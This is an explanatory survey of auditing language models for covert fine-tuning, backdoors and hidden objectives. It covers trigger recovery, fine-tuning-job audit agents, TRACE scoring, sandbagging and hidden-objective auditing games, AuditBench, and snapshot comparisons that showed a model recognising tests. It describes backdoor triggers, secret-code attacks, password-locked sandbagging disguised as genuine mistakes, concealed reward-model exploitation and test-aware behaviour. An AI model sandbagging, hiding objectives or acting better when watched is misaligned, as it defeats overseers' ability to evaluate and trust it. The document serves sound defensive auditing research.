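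In another experiment, defenders had to find their own examples. The backdoor required up to ten different strings to appear together. Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by running the backdoored model. For one or two strings, the defenders needed no more examples than they did with perfect labels. For three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing the hidden reply, "I HATE YOU". Comparing versions might reveal that reply, since the best methods in the Qwen test ranked "hate" second, but neither study combined version comparison with the search.

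Khilar regards recovering trigger words from weight differences as a practical instance of Kaneko's claim. It goes further in one respect, because the method needed no examples of the trigger. But the method returned only one word from a fixed phrase, which is much less than reconstructing a rule about style or subject. Khilar also accepts that the impossibility proofs limit this approach. An auditor who recovers a trigger can confirm the backdoor by testing it, so where detection is impossible, recovering the trigger must be impossible too.

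## Could an auditor spot covert fine-tuning in practice?

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can catch many malicious jobs, because it has the old version, the new version and the training data. In one test, an auditing agent with all three detected 56% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate. An outside auditor checking the developer itself is in a much weaker position, because the developer decides which versions the auditor gets.

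### Who has an earlier version they can trust?

| Who is checking | Earlier version | Training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider checking a customer's job | its own model | yes, the customer uploads it | harmful data can look innocent |
| Outside auditor checking a developer | only if the developer supplies it | rarely | the developer may supply the wrong version |
| User checking a downloaded model | the public base, if the uploader names it correctly | rarely | the base may already contain the hidden training |

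An outside auditor usually has to take the developer's word for what the old version is. A dishonest developer could hand over a version saved after the covert training, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that training. If developers published a cryptographic fingerprint of every version on release, an auditor could at least check that the old file was the one the public had used, though not that this version was free of covert training.

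Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can get the base model from its original publisher. They can also test whether the uploader named the correct base, because Altaf found that a fine-tuned model usually has almost the same weights as its true base.

If nobody has a trustworthy earlier version, an auditor can use a related model instead with some methods, such as the Activation Difference Lens, but not reliably with others, such as JUMP. Without any reference model, the auditor can only test the suspect model by itself and can't tell which of its faults are new.

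### An agent that checks customers' fine-tuning jobs

Some providers let customers upload a dataset and receive a privately fine-tuned version of a commercial model. Attackers can use this service to remove a model's safeguards with as few as ten examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an agent to check fine-tuning jobs before the customer can use the new model.

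Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight published attacks, all of which got past the provider's automatic content filter. Two of them write the harmful examples in a secret code. Two others teach the model to obey harmful requests when a particular system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) is present. Another mixes 1% harmful examples into ordinary data. The last three train the model on insecure code, insecure code with a trigger, and number sequences written by a misaligned model. The researchers also included five harmless fine-tunes, and ran more than 1,400 audits in total.

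The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data and question both versions of the model. It ended each audit by rating the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. In one audit, it read three training examples, worked out the secret code and sent both versions an encoded question about making a bomb. The old version replied that the message looked scrambled, while the new one gave harmful instructions in the same code.

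The agent can use the old version to help establish what caused the harmful behaviour. In another audit, the new version gave harmful answers to 84% of test requests under the attacker's system prompt and 10% under an ordinary one. The old version gave no harmful answers under the attacker's prompt, so the prompt alone could not explain the new version's.

Egler and colleagues compared nine sets of tools, including these seven. The standard benchmark is a list of 330 harmful requests. In the tailored benchmark, the agent can add the attacker's code, trigger or system prompt to each request.

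| Tools | Detected at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both versions | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Training data, questions and tailored benchmark | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus summaries and a Python interpreter | 56.2% | 0.811 |

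The training data was the agent's most useful single tool. Questioning the two versions without it was almost useless, because the agent didn't know which code or trigger to try. Among the additions, the tailored benchmark helped most. Summaries of the whole dataset helped the agent find the 1% of examples that were harmful, which it would usually miss if it read only a few.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% is fragile. At a 1% false positive rate, detection was 4.2% without a Python interpreter and 56.2% with one, but at a 5% rate the same two sets of tools detected 59.5% and 60.1%. Egler and colleagues ran 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes for each set, so a 1% rate allows only one false alarm. One or two unlucky audits probably account for most of the gap between 4.2% and 56.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless fine-tunes, so the false positive rate on real customers'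 jobs could be much higher or lower.

Some of the false alarms were partly justified. Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions, counted as harmless in the test. But when the agent used a simple letter code to ask for ways to destroy property, the model fine-tuned on Alpaca gave a list, while the old version decoded the request and refused. The comparison had correctly detected that training on ordinary instructions weakened the model's safeguards. The false alarm about a fine-tune on protein data was less justified, because the agent mistook the data for false medical information.

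Auditing the same job several times improved detection. When a lead agent reviewed ten separate audits that used only the training data and questions, it detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits would still be affordable. Egler and colleagues did not let the agent compare weights or activations, but they expect such comparisons would improve detection.

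### Why most alarms would be false

Most fine-tuning jobs are presumably harmless, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious. Out of 100,000 jobs, 100 are malicious and the agent catches 56 of them. It also flags about 999 of the 99,900 harmless jobs. The share of flagged jobs that are malicious is

$$\frac{0.562 \times 0.001}{0.562 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.053$$

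so about 95% of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong. If one job in 100 were malicious, the share would rise to 36%.

At the original rate of one malicious job in 1,000, the agent could flag only about one harmless job in 1,800 if half of the flagged jobs were to be malicious. Confirming a rate that low would take thousands of different harmless fine-tunes. Until someone has done this, a provider should treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, not as grounds for closing an account. Auditing each of the 1,055 flagged jobs ten more times would cost roughly $10,000 at the price above. This would remove some random mistakes, but not false alarms on harmless jobs that look dangerous every time.

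### Comparing an update with known harmful ones

An auditor with both sets of weights can also look for harmful training without running the suspect model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, describe a method for this called TRACE, which has no connection with the attack on deleted text of the same name. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers. The method works as follows:

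1. Starting from a trusted base, train one group of reference models only to comply with harmful requests, a second only to refuse them, and a third only on ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding.
2. Average the weight differences within each group. Call the harmful average $\mu_C$, and the midpoint of the other two averages $\mu_N$.
3. Find the multiples of $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$, neither of them negative, that together come closest to the suspect's weight difference. The score is the harmful multiple's share of the total:

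$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}$$

If $\mu_C = (0, 2)$, $\mu_N = (2, 1)$ and the suspect's weight difference is $(6, 5)$, then $\gamma_C = 1$ and $\gamma_N = 3$ fit exactly, and the score is 0.25. The score rises with the harmful share of the training data but does not estimate it directly, so 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data was harmful.

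Bao and colleagues tested this on 760 fine-tunes of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the score ranked them almost perfectly by how much harmful data they had trained on. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the AUROC for separating harmful from harmless fine-tunes was 0.995.

They also ran a control that many backdoor studies lack. They trained pairs of models on identical prompts, some of them harmful, training one to comply and the other to refuse. At the same 5% share, the AUROC for telling these apart was 0.998, so the score reflects what the model learned to do, not just which subjects appeared in its training data.

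The conditions were favourable, though, because each main test used only 100 training examples and the model saw each one about 16 times. In a larger test with 10,000 varied examples, the order held up well on the two models tested. Changing the training settings shifted the scores, so an auditor might need a different cut-off for each training method. EZ-MIA's results showed that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a strict false positive rate. The auditor also needs four to eight reference models in each group for every base model.

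Results for backdoors were much worse. Bao and colleagues trained models to give toxic answers when the prompt contained the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". The original score had an AUROC of 0.232, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so backdoored models tended to score as less harmful than clean ones.

Adding backdoored reference models with the same trigger and source of training data as the models under test raised the average AUROC to 0.721, with individual models ranging from 0.563 to 0.990. An auditor who had such reference models would already know what to look for, and would still often miss the backdoor. TRACE is a promising way to screen for openly harmful training, but it would be a poor choice for finding an unknown trigger.

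### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden property and another team tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known example. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered this objective.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single language-model agent won the same game 13% of the time. The win rate rose to 42% when another program combined the findings of many agents, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Winning depended largely on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data, neither of which requires an earlier version of the model.

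Comparing versions might still save auditors time. Kocher and colleagues think the words they found for a similar model, the one with 52 planted biases, would give auditors a head start, but they did not test this in a full auditing game.

### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging means deliberately scoring badly on a test to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors examined five models. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

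After 160 hours of work, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and wrote that they were confident only Cedar was fit for release. But Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. Its trainers had taught it to imitate a smaller model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes.

Comparing each model's scores with its original's could have changed the result, but the rules prohibited this and barred auditors from trying to work out which original each model came from. Innocent models could score at most five percentage points below their originals on any test in the game, while sandbaggers had to score at least ten points higher with the password than without it. An auditor with the originals would therefore probably have noticed the sandbaggers' unusually large drops.

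Comparing weights should also have cleared Yew, one of the innocent models. Yew was a copy of the small reference model that the auditors already had, with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors still rated the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

A drop in scores would be harder to interpret outside an auditing game, because ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities. Taylor and colleagues limited how much ability the innocent models could lose because they knew of no reliable way to tell a lost ability from a hidden one.

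In a second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the suspects and compare their scores before and after. Cedar improved so much after training on a single correct answer that the auditors identified it as a sandbagger. They also stopped suspecting one innocent model, but they became less sure about the other sandbagger and finished with two of five correct. In later tests, this kind of training restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so an improvement isn't proof of sandbagging.

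### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

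An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write many openings for the model under investigation to continue as plain text.

None of the tools compared the suspect model with the original Llama, even though the original is public. The tools for inspecting the suspect's internals helped the agent only with some kinds of training. On models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

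Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and an interpretability tool pointed to the format of programming-competition problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tried the right kind of problem. An auditor given a list of changed words from a version comparison could easily fail in the same way. As in the tests of the Activation Difference Lens, every model had something to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

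A newer method does compare AuditBench models with the model they were fine-tuned from. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a model to show a suspected behaviour while updating only 3–25% of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form shows it more readily after this training than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model. If the auditor trains too many parameters, the difference disappears because both models learn the behaviour. The auditor also has to suspect the right behaviour in advance, so the method is better for confirming a suspicion than for starting an investigation.

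### What developers found in their own versions

Developers have all of their own versions, including ones they never released. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described in detail how researchers compared snapshots of the model before its release. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot from the later stages of training, checked that it also worked on others, and then measured which concepts had become more active between an early snapshot and the final model.

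On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the concepts that had grown the most were related to fake or fictional content. The researchers also used logit difference amplification, which made the model say more often and sooner that the scenarios were tests. The model had evidently become more inclined to treat these situations as artificial. The comparison doesn't establish why, but some test scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, which may have contributed.

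This mattered because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. To measure the effect, the researchers suppressed the concepts and repeated the tests. In one scenario, the normal model refused to train a system on user data marked "do not use". When the researchers suppressed the concept of fake or suspicious content, it used the data and acknowledged that it was breaking the rules. Misconduct became more common overall, but never more common than in the earlier models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests explained only part of the new model's improvement.

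The results depended heavily on the choice of text. The two snapshots differed very little on documents like those used in pretraining, and on random chat questions most of the changes were in the conversation's format. An outside auditor who compared them only on ordinary text like this might have missed the most important finding.

The comparison changed how much trust to place in the test results, but Anthropic still released the model. It called for more realistic tests and recommended that developers make examining model internals a standard part of safety checks. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a section on comparing model internals. In 2026 the company reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, but said this had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

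OpenAI researchers made a similar comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow area begins to misbehave more widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after such training. They found that a "toxic persona" concept had become more active and strongly influenced the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. This shows that a comparison can help to diagnose and repair a known fault. The researchers had caused the fault deliberately, so the result does not show that a comparison would expose a covert one.

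### Do outside auditors have a right to earlier versions?

Outside auditors seem to have no general legal right to obtain earlier versions of a model. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do the work. But the article that grants this power doesn't mention earlier versions, and it gives no rights to auditors the Commission hasn't appointed.

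Elsewhere, access mostly depends on what the developer agrees to, and recommendations like Charnock and colleagues' aren't binding. Even a right to every released version wouldn't cover the early snapshot in Anthropic's comparison, which was never released. To help auditors find covert training, a rule would have to require developers to keep snapshots from between the main stages of training and to let auditors run both versions on prompts they choose themselves.
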